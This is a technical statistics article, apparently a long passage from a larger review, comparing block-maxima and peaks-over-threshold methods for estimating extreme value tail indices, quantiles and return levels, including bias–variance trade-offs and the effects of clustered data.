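| BM, PWM | 0.502 | 0.563 | 0.914 |
| POT, PWM | 1.562 | 1.333 | 1.462 |

BM has the smaller variance in every column under either fit, and BM with ML has the smallest of the four. Dombry and Ferreira found the same across the whole range of γ in which both fits have normal errors.

The ratio of the POT entry to the BM entry is the number of exceedances that carry as much information about γ as one block maximum. Under ML, it rises from 1.9 at γ = −0.2 to 2.1 at γ = 0 and 2.2 at γ = 0.2. Under PWM, it falls from 3.1 to 2.4 to 1.6 over the same values of γ. Caires's simulated errors followed the same two trends. Cunnane's figure of 1.65 applies only when γ is known to be 0.

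### The four biases

The ranking reverses for bias. Dombry and Ferreira found under ML what Ferreira and de Haan had found under PWM: at equal k, BM has the larger bias unless ρ = 0. For γ = 0 the POT constants have simple forms, which follow from the second-order condition: B is 1/(1 − ρ)² under ML and 2/[(1 − ρ)(2 − ρ)] under PWM. Calculated values for all four combinations are:

| Method and fit | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −1 |
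|---|---|---|---|
| BM, ML | 1 | 0.714 | 0.697 |
| POT, ML | 1 | 0.444 | 0.250 |
| BM, PWM | 1 | 0.662 | 0.565 |
| POT, PWM | 1 | 0.533 | 0.333 |

The equality at ρ = 0 arises because H(x) is then the derivative of (x^γ − 1)/γ with respect to γ. To a first approximation, maxima from blocks of size r therefore follow a GEV distribution with shape γ + A(r), and the corresponding excesses follow a GP distribution with the same shape. Every sound estimate will converge on γ + A(r), and no choice of method can remove this bias at a given r, because nothing in the extracted values shows that the shape is still changing further out.

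When ρ is negative, the error has a different form from a change in shape, and of the estimates, it affects POT with ML least. This agrees with the usual picture of BM as a method that mixes in lower values, though that picture does not show how large the difference is.

### The best k for each method

Lower variance and higher bias pull in opposite directions, so the comparison has to use the AMSE. With A(t) = c·t^ρ and ρ negative, it is

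AMSE(k) = s²/k + B²c²(k/n)^(−2ρ).

Setting its derivative with respect to k to zero shows that, at the best k, the squared bias equals the variance divided by −2ρ. At ρ = −1 the squared bias is half the variance, as it was at k = 79 in the invented example of the first section. At ρ = −0.5 the two are equal. Solving for k gives

k* = [s²/(−2ρB²c²)]^(1/(1−2ρ)) · n^(−2ρ/(1−2ρ)),

and putting this back into the AMSE gives the optimal value

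AMSE* = K · (B²)^(1/(1−2ρ)) · (s²)^(−2ρ/(1−2ρ)).

The factor K contains n, c and ρ but nothing specific to the method or the fit. When BM and POT share the same A, K cancels from the ratio of their optimal AMSEs:

AMSE*(BM)/AMSE*(POT) = (B²_BM/B²_POT)^(1/(1−2ρ)) · (s²_BM/s²_POT)^(−2ρ/(1−2ρ)).

Since B and s² depend only on γ and ρ, so does the ratio. More data therefore improves both methods by the same factor. Ferreira and de Haan derived the result for any A that meets the second-order condition, without assuming an exact power. (In Dombry and Ferreira's preprint, the formula for the best k contains the square of the variance. The derivation gives the variance itself.)

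The exponents determine how much each constant matters. At ρ = −1, the variance constant has exponent 2/3 and the squared bias constant has exponent 1/3. At ρ = −0.5, both exponents are 1/2. As ρ approaches 0, only the bias constant matters in the limit, and the four methods become equally good because all four bias constants approach 1.

For PWM, Ferreira and de Haan found that BM has a lower optimal AMSE than POT for most combinations of γ and ρ, including negative γ and positive γ close to zero, which they describe as common in hydrology and climate data. POT can be better only when γ is above about 0.2, and then only for some values of ρ. For ML, Dombry and Ferreira found POT better throughout the range they considered, which they called a surprising reversal. POT with ML had the lowest optimal AMSE of all four combinations. The earlier paper plots the ratio of BM to POT and the later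 one plots POT to BM, so a value below 1 favours a different method in each.

At γ = 0 and ρ = −0.5, the optimal AMSE is proportional to |B|·s, which is 0.444 for POT with ML, 0.493 for BM with ML, 0.497 for BM with PWM and 0.616 for POT with PWM. The AMSE of POT with ML is thus only about 10% lower than that of BM with ML. At this ρ, the AMSE falls in proportion to 1/√n, so BM with ML would need 23% more observations to match POT with ML. Close to ρ = −1 the difference is larger, and BM with PWM replaces BM with ML as the second-best method.

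The choice of fitting method matters more for POT than for BM. Changing from ML to PWM raises the optimal AMSE of POT by 39% in this case, but the optimal AMSE of BM by less than 1%. This difference could explain part of the disagreement between earlier comparisons of BM and POT.

### Equal k against best k

An invented case makes the difference between the two comparisons visible. Take n = 10,000 independent observations with γ = 0 and A(t) = 1/√t, so that ρ = −0.5. The table gives the typical error in the estimate of γ, the square root of the AMSE:

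| Values kept | BM, ML | POT, ML | BM, PWM | POT, PWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.110 | 0.145 | 0.116 | 0.168 |
| 100 | 0.099 | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.127 |
| 200 | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.108 | 0.111 |
| 400 | 0.147 | 0.102 | 0.138 | 0.121 |
| Best k | 97 | 225 | 113 | 217 |
| Error at best k | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.100 | 0.111 |

Under ML, BM is more accurate if both methods keep fewer than about 130 values, and POT is more accurate if both keep more. Under PWM, the change comes at about 224 values. A comparison at equal k can therefore favour either method depending on the choice of k, even with the same data and fitting method.

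Equal k puts the POT threshold near the location of the block maxima, since about one observation in r exceeds either level. Both methods then use values from equally far into the tail and extrapolate over the same distance, so any difference in error comes from the selection of values and from the fit. This makes equal k the natural comparison for a mathematician who wants to isolate that difference.

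Comparing the two methods at equal numbers of kept values is odd from an analyst's point of view. Each block maximum is an upper bound on the rest of its block, whereas the GP fit ignores the n − k observations below the threshold when it estimates γ, so equal counts do not give equal amounts of information. Analysts also don't have to choose between k maxima and k exceedances in practice, because those with the full record can lower the threshold and those with only annual maxima cannot use POT.

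The best k is generally larger for POT than for BM. In the example it is 2.3 times as large under ML and 1.9 times under PWM. Dombry and Ferreira read this as a theoretical justification for the old belief that POT makes better use of the data. But a larger best k means only that the optimum lies at a lower threshold. Under PWM, POT's best result uses nearly twice as many values as BM's and is still less accurate. Judging which method uses the data better requires comparing their AMSEs, which do support Dombry and Ferreira's conclusion for ML.

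### From γ to a high quantile

Ferreira and de Haan also proved a theorem for high quantiles under the PWM fit. It covers quantiles far enough out that rp is close to zero, with log(rp) still small compared with √k, which limits how far a sample of given size can support extrapolation. For γ of zero or more, the error in the quantile is then approximately the error in γ multiplied by

a · ∫ s^(γ−1) log s ds, with s from 1 to 1/(rp).

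At γ = 0 the integral is half the square of log(rp). If rp = 0.01, an error of 0.1 in γ changes the estimated quantile by about 1.06 times the scale. The errors in location and scale are smaller, and the methods rank the same for quantiles as for γ.

For negative γ, BM still has the lower variance, as it does at every γ, and under PWM it has the lower optimal AMSE over a large range. But the bias of POT changes sign in places, for instance near γ = −0.2, and the ratio behaves irregularly there. Where B passes through zero, the formula for the optimal AMSE also gives zero because it omits the smaller bias terms that remain, so the comparison of optimal errors is unreliable nearby. Dombry and Ferreira compared only estimates of γ. Errors in location and scale remain important when the tail has a finite end, so their ranking of the four combinations does not settle which is best for quantiles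 in that case.

### When nobody knows the best k

Reaching the optimal AMSE requires choosing the best k, which depends on γ, ρ and c. In practice the analyst is still trying to estimate γ, and k comes from a plot, a rule of thumb or the calendar, so the ranking based on optimal AMSE may not hold.

At ρ = −0.5, using m times the best k multiplies the AMSE by (m + 1/m)/2, for any method. Using twice or half the best k raises the AMSE by 25%, and using three times or a third raises it by 67%. In the example above, POT with ML does no better than BM with its best k if it keeps about 1.6 times its own best k, or its best k divided by about 1.6. Keeping the √n largest values, as the Austrian weather study did, would give k = 100 here. That is less than half the best k for POT, and the typical error of 0.109 is then larger than that of BM with blocks of 100.

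POT had better tools for avoiding such a mistake. Bücher and Zhou list several published procedures that estimate the best threshold from the data, and others that estimate the bias and subtract it, which allows a much larger k and makes the estimate less sensitive to the choice of k. When they wrote in 2018, they knew of no equivalent for BM. They suggest that few people had looked for one because the problem often determines the block length, as with a year. A fixed block can increase the error. If the best block in the example has about 103 observations but the block must be a year of 365, BM with ML keeps 27 values and its typical error rises from 0.099 to 0.138.

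The k that minimizes the AMSE is also a poor choice for a confidence interval. At ρ = −0.5, its bias equals its standard error, so the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate would contain the true γ about 83% of the time instead of 95%. At ρ = −1, the coverage is about 89%. Keeping fewer values brings the coverage closer to 95% but widens the interval.

The comparison also changes for someone who needs a trustworthy interval, and who therefore chooses k so that the bias is small beside the standard error and then compares the methods by variance. Suppose that the analyst in the example allows the bias to be at most a quarter of the standard error. BM with ML can keep 24 values, with a standard error of 0.14, while POT with ML can keep 56, with a standard error of 0.13. BM has less than half the variance per value kept, but POT's smaller bias lets it keep enough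 extra values to have a slightly smaller standard error.

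## Distributions that favour one method

The ranking by optimal AMSE assumed that BM and POT share the same ρ. Where ρ_BM and ρ_POT differ, the errors of the two methods shrink at different speeds as n grows, and the method with the lower ρ eventually has the smaller error, whatever the constants. Bücher and Zhou (2021), in *A Horse Race between the Block Maxima Method and the Peak–over–Threshold Approach*, argue that either method can have this advantage on independent data, depending on the distribution. They also cite a section of a 1989 book by Reiss that already allowed for the error in the GEV approximation, before the theorems of 2015 and 2017.

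### Two pure cases

The Fréchet distribution, F(x) = exp(−x^(−1/γ)) for x > 0, is a GEV distribution with positive γ, so BM can use blocks of one observation and fit all n values with no approximation error. The error in the estimate of γ then falls like 1/√n. The Pareto distribution, with P(X > x) = x^(−1/γ) for x > 1, is a GP distribution, so POT can keep every observation and reach the same rate.

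Neither method's error shrinks as fast as 1/√n on the distribution that favours the other. The excesses of Fréchet observations over a threshold are only approximately GP, and the maximum of r Pareto observations is only approximately GEV. To limit the resulting bias, the analyst has to use a smaller fraction of the sample as n grows.

The constants from the previous section give an idea of the cost when γ = 0, where the Gumbel distribution takes the place of the Fréchet and the exponential takes the place of the Pareto. With n = 3,000, ML fits and the best k for each method, the typical errors in γ are:

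| Sample | BM | POT |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 0.013 (3,000 blocks of one) | 0.048 (660 exceedances) |
| Exponential | 0.052 (260 blocks) | 0.018 (all 3,000 values) |

Using the wrong method multiplies the error by three or four. At its best k, BM overestimates γ by about 0.03 for exponential data, which exaggerates the far tail, while POT underestimates it by about 0.03 for Gumbel data, which understates the tail.

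Any correctly specified model that uses the whole sample achieves the rate 1/√n. Here, that rate requires the ordinary observations to follow exactly the same formula as the extreme ones, an assumption that extreme value methods are designed to avoid.

### Why the two values of ρ part at −1

The two values of ρ can differ because of the half step in V(t) ≈ U(t + ½), the relation between the levels that the two second-order conditions use. Near t, the level U rises by about a(t)/t for each extra observation, so the half step adds about a(t)/(2t). This addition grows like t^(γ−1). When the block becomes x times as long, it therefore changes by (x^(γ−1) − 1)·a(t)/(2t). Dividing by the scale a(t) and comparing the result with the function H at ρ = −1 gives, apart from smaller terms,

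A_BM(t) ≈ A_POT(t) + (1 − γ)/(2t).

For ρ between −1 and 0, the extra term is negligible and both methods have the same ρ. If A_POT shrinks faster than 1/t, the extra term dominates and ρ_BM is −1, however low ρ_POT is. For exponential data, A_POT = 0, so A_BM is just the extra term, 1/(2t).

When A_POT is of order 1/t, the two terms can cancel. This happens for the GEV distribution, where A_POT(t) is about −(1 − γ)/(2t) and the BM error is zero. *On large deviation for extremes* (Drees, de Haan and Li) proves the relation from POT to BM and from BM to POT. It excludes the case in which the terms cancel, because the second condition may then fail or hold with a different ρ.

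The extra term also vanishes at γ = 1, because there the half step raises every level by the same constant, which the fitted location absorbs. The "standard" Pareto and Fréchet distributions in textbooks both have γ = 1. For the standard Pareto, V(t) = t + 1/2 + 1/(12t) + …, so ρ_BM is −2 instead of −1. BM still cannot reach the 1/√n rate, but it comes closer than it does for other Pareto distributions. For any γ other than 1, at least one of the two methods has a ρ of −1 or higher.

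### The best rate for a given ρ

Suppose the bias behaves like (n/k)^ρ with ρ negative, and ignore all constants. The variance is 1/k, and the squared bias is (n/k)^(2ρ). The best rate comes from the k at which they are equal:

(n/k)^(2ρ) = 1/k, which gives k = n^(−2ρ/(1−2ρ)).

The typical error is then of order 1/√k, or n^(ρ/(1−2ρ)). The exact minimum of the AMSE, derived earlier, differs only in the constant in front. With n = 3,000 the formulas give:

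| ρ | k | Rate of the error | Value at n = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | n^(1/2), or 55 | n^(−1/4) | 0.135 |
| −1 | n^(2/3), or 208 | n^(−1/3) | 0.069 |
| −2 | n^(4/5), or 605 | n^(−2/5) | 0.041 |
| −∞ | n, or 3,000 | n^(−1/2) | 0.018 |

Bücher and Zhou report that Hall and Welsh (1984) proved this convergence rate to be the best possible for POT under specific assumptions about the distribution. For BM, they knew the rate only for the ML and PWM estimates, and they listed as an open question whether it is optimal in the cases where BM is faster.

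### Which distributions favour which method

The 2018 preprint of the article tabulates γ and both values of ρ for common distributions. The last column here shows the method with the faster rate.

| Distribution | γ | ρ_POT | ρ_BM | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Pareto | γ | −∞ | −1 | POT |
| Exponential | 0 | −∞ | −1 | POT |
| Uniform | −1 | −∞ | −1 | POT |
| Student t, ν < 2 | 1/ν | −2/ν | −1 | POT |
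| Student t, ν ≥ 2 | 1/ν | −2/ν | −2/ν | Neither |
| Burr, λ < 1 | 1/(λτ) | −1/λ | −1 | POT |
| Burr, λ ≥ 1 | 1/(λτ) | −1/λ | −1/λ | Neither |
| Normal | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Gamma, shape other than 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Weibull, shape other than 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Fréchet | positive | −1 | −∞ | BM |
| GEV | γ | −1 | −∞ | BM |

The Burr distribution has P(X > x) = [η/(η + x^τ)]^λ, and its rows assume τ ≠ 1, since τ = 1 makes it a GP distribution. Rows that list different values of ρ for the two methods assume γ ≠ 1. The Cauchy distribution (t with ν = 1) has γ = 1, and its ρ is −2 for both methods. The preprint's commentary on its table reverses some of the conditions, giving ν > 2 where the tabulated values require ν < 2, and λ > 1 where they require λ < 1.

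In this list, BM has the faster rate only for the GEV distribution and its special cases, but other examples are easy to construct. Replacing P(X > x) with −log F(x) in the Burr formula gives a distribution with ρ_BM = −1/λ. When λ < 1, this distribution favours BM, just as the ordinary Burr distribution favours POT.

The two methods converge at the same rate for Student t distributions with finite variance, since these all have ν above 2. The t distributions that favour POT have γ above 1/2, where PWM estimates no longer have approximately normal errors, so in practice POT's advantage applies to ML estimates. For the uniform distribution, the comparison applies only to PWM, because its γ of −1 is outside the range where ML estimates converge.

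For the normal, gamma and Weibull distributions, the table gives no reason to prefer either method, and both do badly. For normal data in blocks of r observations, the bias is roughly −1/(2 log r), so halving it takes blocks of about r² observations. Belzile and Davison describe a result by Smith (1987) that a GEV distribution whose shape depends on the block length is closer to the true distribution of the maximum than one with the limiting shape. The fit estimates this shape, which for normal data is −0.20 for blocks of 10, −0.12 for blocks of 100 and −0.08 for blocks of 1,000 by the formula, although the limit is 0. For POT, a threshold that one observation in 100 exceeds gives about −0.13. These negative shapes work well for modest extrapolation, but they imply a finite upper bound that the normal distribution does not have, so both methods will underestimate sufficiently extreme levels.

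### Constants against rates

At n = 3,000, the figures of 0.069 for ρ = −1 and 0.041 for ρ = −2 assume that every constant is 1, so the gap between them does not settle which method is more accurate. The ratio of the two rates is n^(1/15), which is 1.7 at n = 3,000 and only 2.5 at a million. If the method with the faster rate has a constant twice as large, its error is smaller only when n exceeds 2^15, or 32,768. If its constant is three times as large, n must exceed 14 million.

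Constants that differ this much require large differences in the bias, because the error grows only as a root of the bias coefficient c. At ρ = −2 it is the fifth root, so c has to be 32 times as large to double the error. Values of c this large can arise when a sample mixes two kinds of observation.

In an invented mixture, 99% of observations are exponential with mean 1 and 1% are exponential with mean 3. The far tail comes almost entirely from the second group, so it is exponential, with γ = 0, ρ_POT = −2 and ρ_BM = −1, and the rates favour POT. But the second group outnumbers the first only above a level of about 6.9, which roughly six observations in 3,000 exceed. The rate formula gives k = 605, which would include about 17 values from the second group and 588 from the first. By the expansion above, A_POT(t) falls below the 1/(2t) that limits BM only when t passes about 8 million. At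 any realistic sample size, the data therefore do not reach the part of the distribution that the values of ρ describe.

### Simulations of two variables

The cleanest numerical test of the different rates is in a companion study, *On second order conditions in the multivariate block maxima* (Bücher, Volgushev and Zou, 2018). It concerns the dependence between the extremes of two variables, not the tail of one. Suppose each variable exceeds its own high level with probability 1/t. The probability that at least one does so is 1/t if the extremes always coincide and close to 2/t if they are independent. Multiplying this probability by t/2 gives a measure of dependence that ranges from 0.5, when the extremes always coincide, to about 1, when they are independent. Its true value was 0.75 in all three simulated models.

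The POT estimate counts the observations in which at least one variable is among its k largest values. For BM, the researchers took the maximum of each variable in each block and averaged a function of the ranks of these maxima. They proved that the values of ρ for the two methods are related much as they are for one variable, with the same boundary at −1. They then chose one model with ρ = −1 for both methods and two in which one method had ρ = −2. For each sample size they drew 3,000 samples and tried block sizes from 1 to 30 and thresholds that kept 1% to 40% of the data. They compared the smallest mean squared error of each method. The table gives the error of BM divided by that of POT, so a value below 1 favours BM.

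| n | Both ρ = −1 | ρ_BM = −2, ρ_POT = −1 | ρ_BM = −1, ρ_POT = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.21 | 0.23 | 3.25 |
| 2,000 | 1.13 | 0.20 | 3.75 |
| 5,000 | 1.14 | 0.15 | 4.10 |
| 10,000 | 1.09 | 0.12 | 4.76 |

The method with the lower ρ had the smaller squared error each time, and its advantage grew with n. Based on the rates alone, the ratio of squared errors should grow by a factor of 10^(2/15), or 1.36, between n = 1,000 and n = 10,000. The observed factors are 1.9 in the model that favours BM and 1.5 in the one that favours POT. At n = 1,000, the rates alone would give a ratio of 2.5, but the observed ratios were 4.3 and 3.3, so the constants in these models enlarged the difference. In the plots for n = 5,000, the variances behaved similarly across the models, and the gain came from a much smaller squared bias for the method with ρ = −2.

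These results confirm that the difference in rates can matter with a few thousand observations, but the numbers do not carry over to a single tail. Both estimates use only ranks and do not require fitting γ, location or scale. The researchers also built the models to have particular values of ρ and chose each method's best k by comparing estimates with the true values.

### Choosing without knowing the distribution

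An analyst with one sample knows neither ρ_BM nor ρ_POT, and can learn little from the tail about which is lower. The exponential and Gumbel distributions favour opposite methods, yet the level that one observation in ten exceeds is 2.30 for exponential data and 2.25 for Gumbel data. With n = 3,000, the standard error of this level is about 0.055, as large as the gap. A plot of the whole sample would clearly distinguish the two, because the exponential density is highest at its lower end and the Gumbel density is not. However, this difference is among the ordinary observations, and it helps the analyst choose a method only if the same formula holds in the tail.

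In 2018, Bücher and Zhou listed a test of whether ρ_BM is at most ρ_POT among their open problems. Belzile and Davison's 2026 block-length test addresses the narrower question of whether the observations, or the maxima of short blocks, already behave like draws from a GEV distribution. The analyst divides these values into groups of m. If the values follow a GEV distribution with location b, scale a and shape γ, the largest in each group must have location b + a(m^γ − 1)/γ, scale a·m^γ and the same γ. The analyst fits the data once under these constraints and once with separate parameters for the largest values, then compares the two likelihoods.

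The most flexible version of the test allows the location, scale and shape of the largest values all to differ from the predicted ones. The other two versions fix the shape, which is hard to estimate and usually changes slowly with block length. Fixing it makes a difference easier to detect in small samples. A clear rejection at m = 2 would rule out blocks of one, and with them the pure case for BM. Failure to reject is weaker evidence, because a small sample may not reveal a difference. The test does not measure how well a GP distribution fits the excesses.

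How the data arose can be a better guide to the choice of method than a test. Neves and Xu point out that many records analysts treat as raw observations are already maxima, such as daily maximum temperatures or hourly maximum wind speeds. A POT analysis of such a record combines the two methods. If each recorded value is the largest of many similar readings, the values may approximately follow a GEV distribution, and short blocks may suffice. But the approximation can still fail, as it did for the daily maximum gusts in California.

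Neves and Xu also drew 1,000 samples of 10,000 observations from a Pareto distribution with γ = 1/4, which favours POT, and fitted the GEV distribution by ML with block sizes from 1 to 100. The mean squared error was lowest with short blocks. By the formula above, A_BM(r) is 0.375/r here, so A is only 0.04 for blocks of 10. Blocks of 100 would reduce it to 0.004 but make the standard error about three times as large. Always using long blocks would therefore make BM look worse on such data than it does with short ones.

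The rates do not justify switching methods when the distribution is unknown. Many of the common distributions in the table have the same ρ for both methods, so the comparison of constants in the previous section, which slightly favours POT with ML, is more relevant. More of the remaining common distributions favour POT than BM, but an analyst's data may not resemble the distributions in the table.

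The values of ρ are more useful for reading simulation studies, where the distribution is known. Drawing observations from a GEV distribution gives BM the faster rate from the start, and drawing them from a GP distribution does the same for POT. A simulation meant to guide the choice for real data should therefore include distributions that favour each method, and some, such as the normal or a mixture, for which both approximations are poor.

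## Clustered data: single-observation risk and per-block risk

The theorems so far assume independent observations, but real extremes often occur in clusters. One storm raises the waves for many hours, a market crash brings several days of heavy losses, and several of a language model's outputs for the same prompt may all score high. With such data, the chance that one observation exceeds a level, which POT estimates directly, no longer determines the chance that a block contains an exceedance, which BM estimates directly.

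This section assumes that every observation has the same distribution F and that the dependence between two observations weakens as they get farther apart.

### What clustering does to each method

Suppose Z₁, Z₂, … are independent and each observation is the larger of two neighbouring values, Xᵢ = max(Zᵢ, Zᵢ₋₁). The Z values 3, 9, 1, 4, 2 then produce the observations 9, 9, 4, 4. Every large Z appears twice, so the extremes come in pairs.

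POT still estimates the right quantities, because the limit theorem for excesses concerns a single observation and clustering does not change F. For an ML fit, the analyst computes the likelihood as if the excesses were independent. Bücher and Zhou report that most POT estimators have the same bias as with independent data but usually a higher variance. In the paired series, 100 exceedances are 50 values recorded twice, so the estimates vary as much as estimates from 50 values.

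The size of the increase depends on the tail. *Return level estimation* (Vorstermans, 2019), a master's thesis from Rotterdam, calculates it for an autoregressive series, in which each value is φ times the previous one plus a new heavy-tailed shock. The thesis estimates a positive γ with the Hill estimator, the average logarithm of the ratio of each exceedance to the threshold. Dependence multiplies the estimator's variance by (1 + q)/(1 − q), where q = φ^(1/γ) is the probability that an exceedance is still above the threshold after being multiplied by φ. At γ = 0.25 the factor is 1.13 for φ = 0.5 and 4.8 for φ = 0.9, so at φ = 0.9, 100 exceedances carry as much information as 21 independent ones.

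BM largely avoids this problem because the maxima of neighbouring blocks usually lie far apart in time. They are therefore nearly independent, and the variance of the estimated γ remains s²/k. A cluster that straddles a boundary can supply the maxima of two blocks, but this is rare when blocks are much longer than clusters. But clustering can increase the bias of BM, because a block of r observations contains fewer than r separate events, so the distribution of its maximum may be further from the GEV limit.

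### The extremal index

In the paired series, let H be the distribution function of each Z. An observation is at most x when both of its Z values are at most x, so F = H². The maximum of r observations is at most x when all r + 1 underlying Z values are, which has probability H(x)^(r+1) = F(x)^((r+1)/2). The maximum of 100 observations therefore has about the same distribution as the maximum of 50 independent draws from F.

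The extremal index θ generalizes this factor of one half. For long blocks and high levels x,

P(block maximum ≤ x) ≈ F(x)^(θr).

Bücher and Zhou cite a 1983 theorem by Leadbetter, under which such a θ between 0 and 1 exists if the dependence fades fast enough and the rescaled maxima have a limit. θ equals 1 for independent data and 1/2 for the paired series, and its reciprocal is the average number of exceedances in a cluster. In another Rotterdam thesis, *Comparing the Block Maxima and Peak over Threshold method in quantifying risk*, Nuis estimated θ at 0.44 for 3,550 daily returns on a portfolio of European stocks and bonds, which implies an average of 2.3 exceedances per cluster and about 1,570 roughly independent clusters.

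The extremal index θ describes clustering in the limit of high thresholds, so it may not reflect clustering at the levels a sample reaches. An autoregressive series with normal shocks has θ = 1, but when φ is near 1 its exceedances visibly cluster at any practical threshold.

The effect on the GEV distribution follows from the formula above. If independent draws from F give block maxima with location b, scale a and shape γ, clustering raises their distribution to the power θ:

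exp{−θ[1 + γ(x − b)/a]^(−1/γ)}.

Since θ = (θ^(−γ))^(−1/γ), we can move it inside the square brackets, which then contain θ^(−γ)[1 + γ(x − b)/a]. This equals 1 + γ(x − b_θ)/a_θ if

a_θ = a·θ^γ and b_θ = b − a(1 − θ^γ)/γ.

The block maxima therefore still follow a GEV distribution with the same γ, but with a different location and scale. As γ approaches 0, the scale approaches a and (1 − θ^γ)/γ approaches log(1/θ), so the location becomes b − a·log(1/θ). The 2018 preprint by Bücher and Zhou implies that both parameters are unchanged at γ = 0, but only the scale is unchanged.

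### A probability wrong by a factor of two

Suppose θ = 0.5, γ = 0, each block has 100 observations, and P(X > x) = e^(−x) far into the tail. If the data were independent, the block maxima would have location log 100 = 4.61 and scale 1. Clustering lowers the location by log 2, to 3.91.

One observation in 10,000 exceeds the level 9.21. An analyst who estimates the GEV parameters perfectly but treats the observations as independent would put this probability at e^(−(9.21 − 3.91))/100 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000. Dividing by θ corrects the estimate.

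At any γ, an uncorrected BM fit estimates θ times the true single-observation probability. The estimated quantile is too low by a·log 2 when γ = 0, and by about 16% far into the tail when γ = 0.25. In the portfolio data, Nuis's corrected BM estimate of the daily loss exceeded on 1% of days was 2.61%. Without the correction it would have been about 2.22%, and the sample quantile is 2.49%.

An analyst who uses POT makes the opposite mistake when asked about blocks. A block of 100 observations contains 0.01 exceedances of 9.21 on average, so the analyst concludes that one block in 100 has an exceedance. But the exceedances come in pairs, so only about one block in 200 has any.

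### Choosing between a quantile and a return level

The relevant probability depends on the use. An insurer that pays every claim needs the single-observation probability. The designer of a sea wall that fails at the first overtopping needs the probability that at least one wave overtops the wall in a year, however many others follow in the same storm.

For the return level, setting the clustered GEV distribution equal to 1 − 1/T gives

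[1 + γ(x − b_θ)/a_θ]^(−1/γ) = −log(1 − 1/T),

and solving for x gives

x = b_θ + a_θ{[−log(1 − 1/T)]^(−γ) − 1}/γ ≈ b_θ + a_θ(T^γ − 1)/γ.

Neither θ nor r appears in the formula, because the fitted parameters already describe whole blocks. The preprint by Bücher and Zhou multiplies the logarithm by r, which would be correct only if the probability referred to a single observation. For the Hartford floods, with r = 365, this would reduce the 100-year level from 29.1 feet to 14.3, well below the location of the annual maxima. The formula for heavy tails in Bücher and Segers (2018), *Inference for heavy tailed stationary time series based on sliding blocks*, has no such factor.

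With λ = kr/n exceedances per block, the four formulas are:

| Method | Level that one observation exceeds with probability p | Level that one block in T exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| BM | b_θ + a_θ[(θrp)^(−γ) − 1]/γ | b_θ + a_θ(T^γ − 1)/γ |
| POT | t + σ[(np/k)^(−γ) − 1]/γ | t + σ[(θλT)^γ − 1]/γ |

Estimating a high quantile with BM requires θ, as does estimating a return level with POT. Bücher and Zhou therefore recommend POT for high quantiles and BM for return levels. They note that estimators of θ usually require one or two further tuning choices and are often quite variable.

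Bücher and Segers tested return levels estimated without θ on daily S&P 500 returns from 1967 to 2016. From each ten-year window they took the maxima of overlapping quarter-long blocks and estimated the levels that one quarter in 20, 40 and 80 should exceed. They then checked whether the following quarter exceeded those levels. Over 160 quarters, the expected numbers of exceedances were 8, 4 and 2. The counts were 10, 7 and 1 for losses and 7, 3 and 1 for gains. The largest excess, 7 exceedances for losses against an expected 4, is unremarkable, since chance alone would produce at least 7 about 11% of the time.

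That test did not include a POT estimate for comparison. Bücher and Zhou list comparing the two methods for quantiles and return levels, with θ estimated, as an open problem. They recommend whichever method avoids estimating θ, so the value of their recommendation depends on how much error that estimation adds.

### What estimating θ costs

Vorstermans uses an estimator of θ based on the block maxima. For each block, the analyst multiplies r by the fraction of the whole sample that exceeds the block's maximum. The estimate is 1 divided by the average of these products. This works because P(block maximum ≤ x) is approximately exp[−θr·P(X > x)], so the products behave like exponential variables with mean 1/θ. If F were known, the standard error from k blocks would be about θ/√k, or 14% of θ for 50 blocks.

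At γ = 0, a 14% error in θ moves the BM quantile by 0.14a, however far out the quantile lies. The effect of an error in γ grows with distance. With 50 blocks and ML, an error of one standard error in γ (0.098) moves the quantile by about 1.0a at rp = 0.01. Estimating θ then adds only about 2% to the variance, if the two errors are independent. At rp = 0.2 the two effects are about equal, so not having to estimate θ matters mainly for modest extrapolation. A poor tuning choice can cause a larger error in θ, but estimating θ as 0.7 instead of 0.5 still shifts the quantile by only 0.34a.

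Simulations of high quantiles do not clearly favour POT either. Nuis generated 1,000 series of 2,000 observations for each of 400 strengths of dependence and estimated the level that one observation in 10,000 exceeds. The POT fit used 20 values, while the BM fit used 100 maxima and corrected for an estimated θ. The two methods had similar errors over much of the range, and the errors rose with dependence. It is unclear which method was better, because the abstract favours POT at low dependence and BM at high dependence, while the conclusion reverses this. *Extreme quantile estimation under serial dependence* (Wu, 2018), a third Rotterdam master's thesis, compared six estimators on heavy-tailed series. For linear dependence, the best was an ML fit to the maxima of overlapping blocks, which contradicts the rule that POT suits quantiles.

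### Keeping only the peak of each cluster

Hydrologists usually avoid dependent exceedances by keeping only the largest value in each cluster, as Caires did with storms. This requires a rule for separating clusters, such as starting a new one after m consecutive observations below the threshold. A small m splits one storm into several, while a large m merges separate storms.

The peaks are nearly independent, and in the limit their excesses follow the same GP distribution as the excesses of all observations. The number of clusters that exceed a level x is proportional to θ·P(X > x). θ therefore cancels when we compute the fraction of clusters exceeding the threshold t that also exceed x, which is P(X > x)/P(X > t).

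Keeping only the cluster peaks can even improve the estimate of γ. Among k exceedances there are about θk peaks, so the variance of the Hill estimator from the peaks is 1/θ times what k independent exceedances would give. For the autoregressive series, θ = 1 − q, so this factor is 1/(1 − q), compared with (1 + q)/(1 − q) for all the exceedances. At γ = 1 and φ = 0.5 the factors are 2 and 3. Using all the exceedances gives a larger variance because a cluster of five gets five times the weight of a single exceedance, though each comes from one event. In the paired series all clusters have the same size, so both factors are 2.

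Cluster peaks also let POT answer both questions, provided the analyst uses the right count. For a single-observation quantile, σ and γ come from the peaks, but k/n must still count every exceedance. Using the number of peaks there would understate the probability by the factor θ, the same error as in an uncorrected BM fit. For a return level, the relevant count is the average number of peaks per block, λ_c, and the formula is

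x ≈ t + σ[(λ_c·T)^γ − 1]/γ.

A separate estimate of θ is unnecessary, but the rule for separating clusters still affects λ_c. At γ = 0, counting 20% too many clusters raises the return level by about 0.18σ.

### Return levels: equal counts and full records

Vorstermans compared the large-sample variances of heavy-tailed return levels estimated from k block maxima and from k exceedances. For independent data, POT had the smaller variance only for return periods T between 1.43 and 4.98, and the ratio of POT's variance to BM's approached π²/6 as T grew. This limit matches Cunnane's break-even figure of 1.645 because the logarithm of a Fréchet maximum follows a Gumbel distribution and the logarithm of a Pareto excess ratio is exponential.

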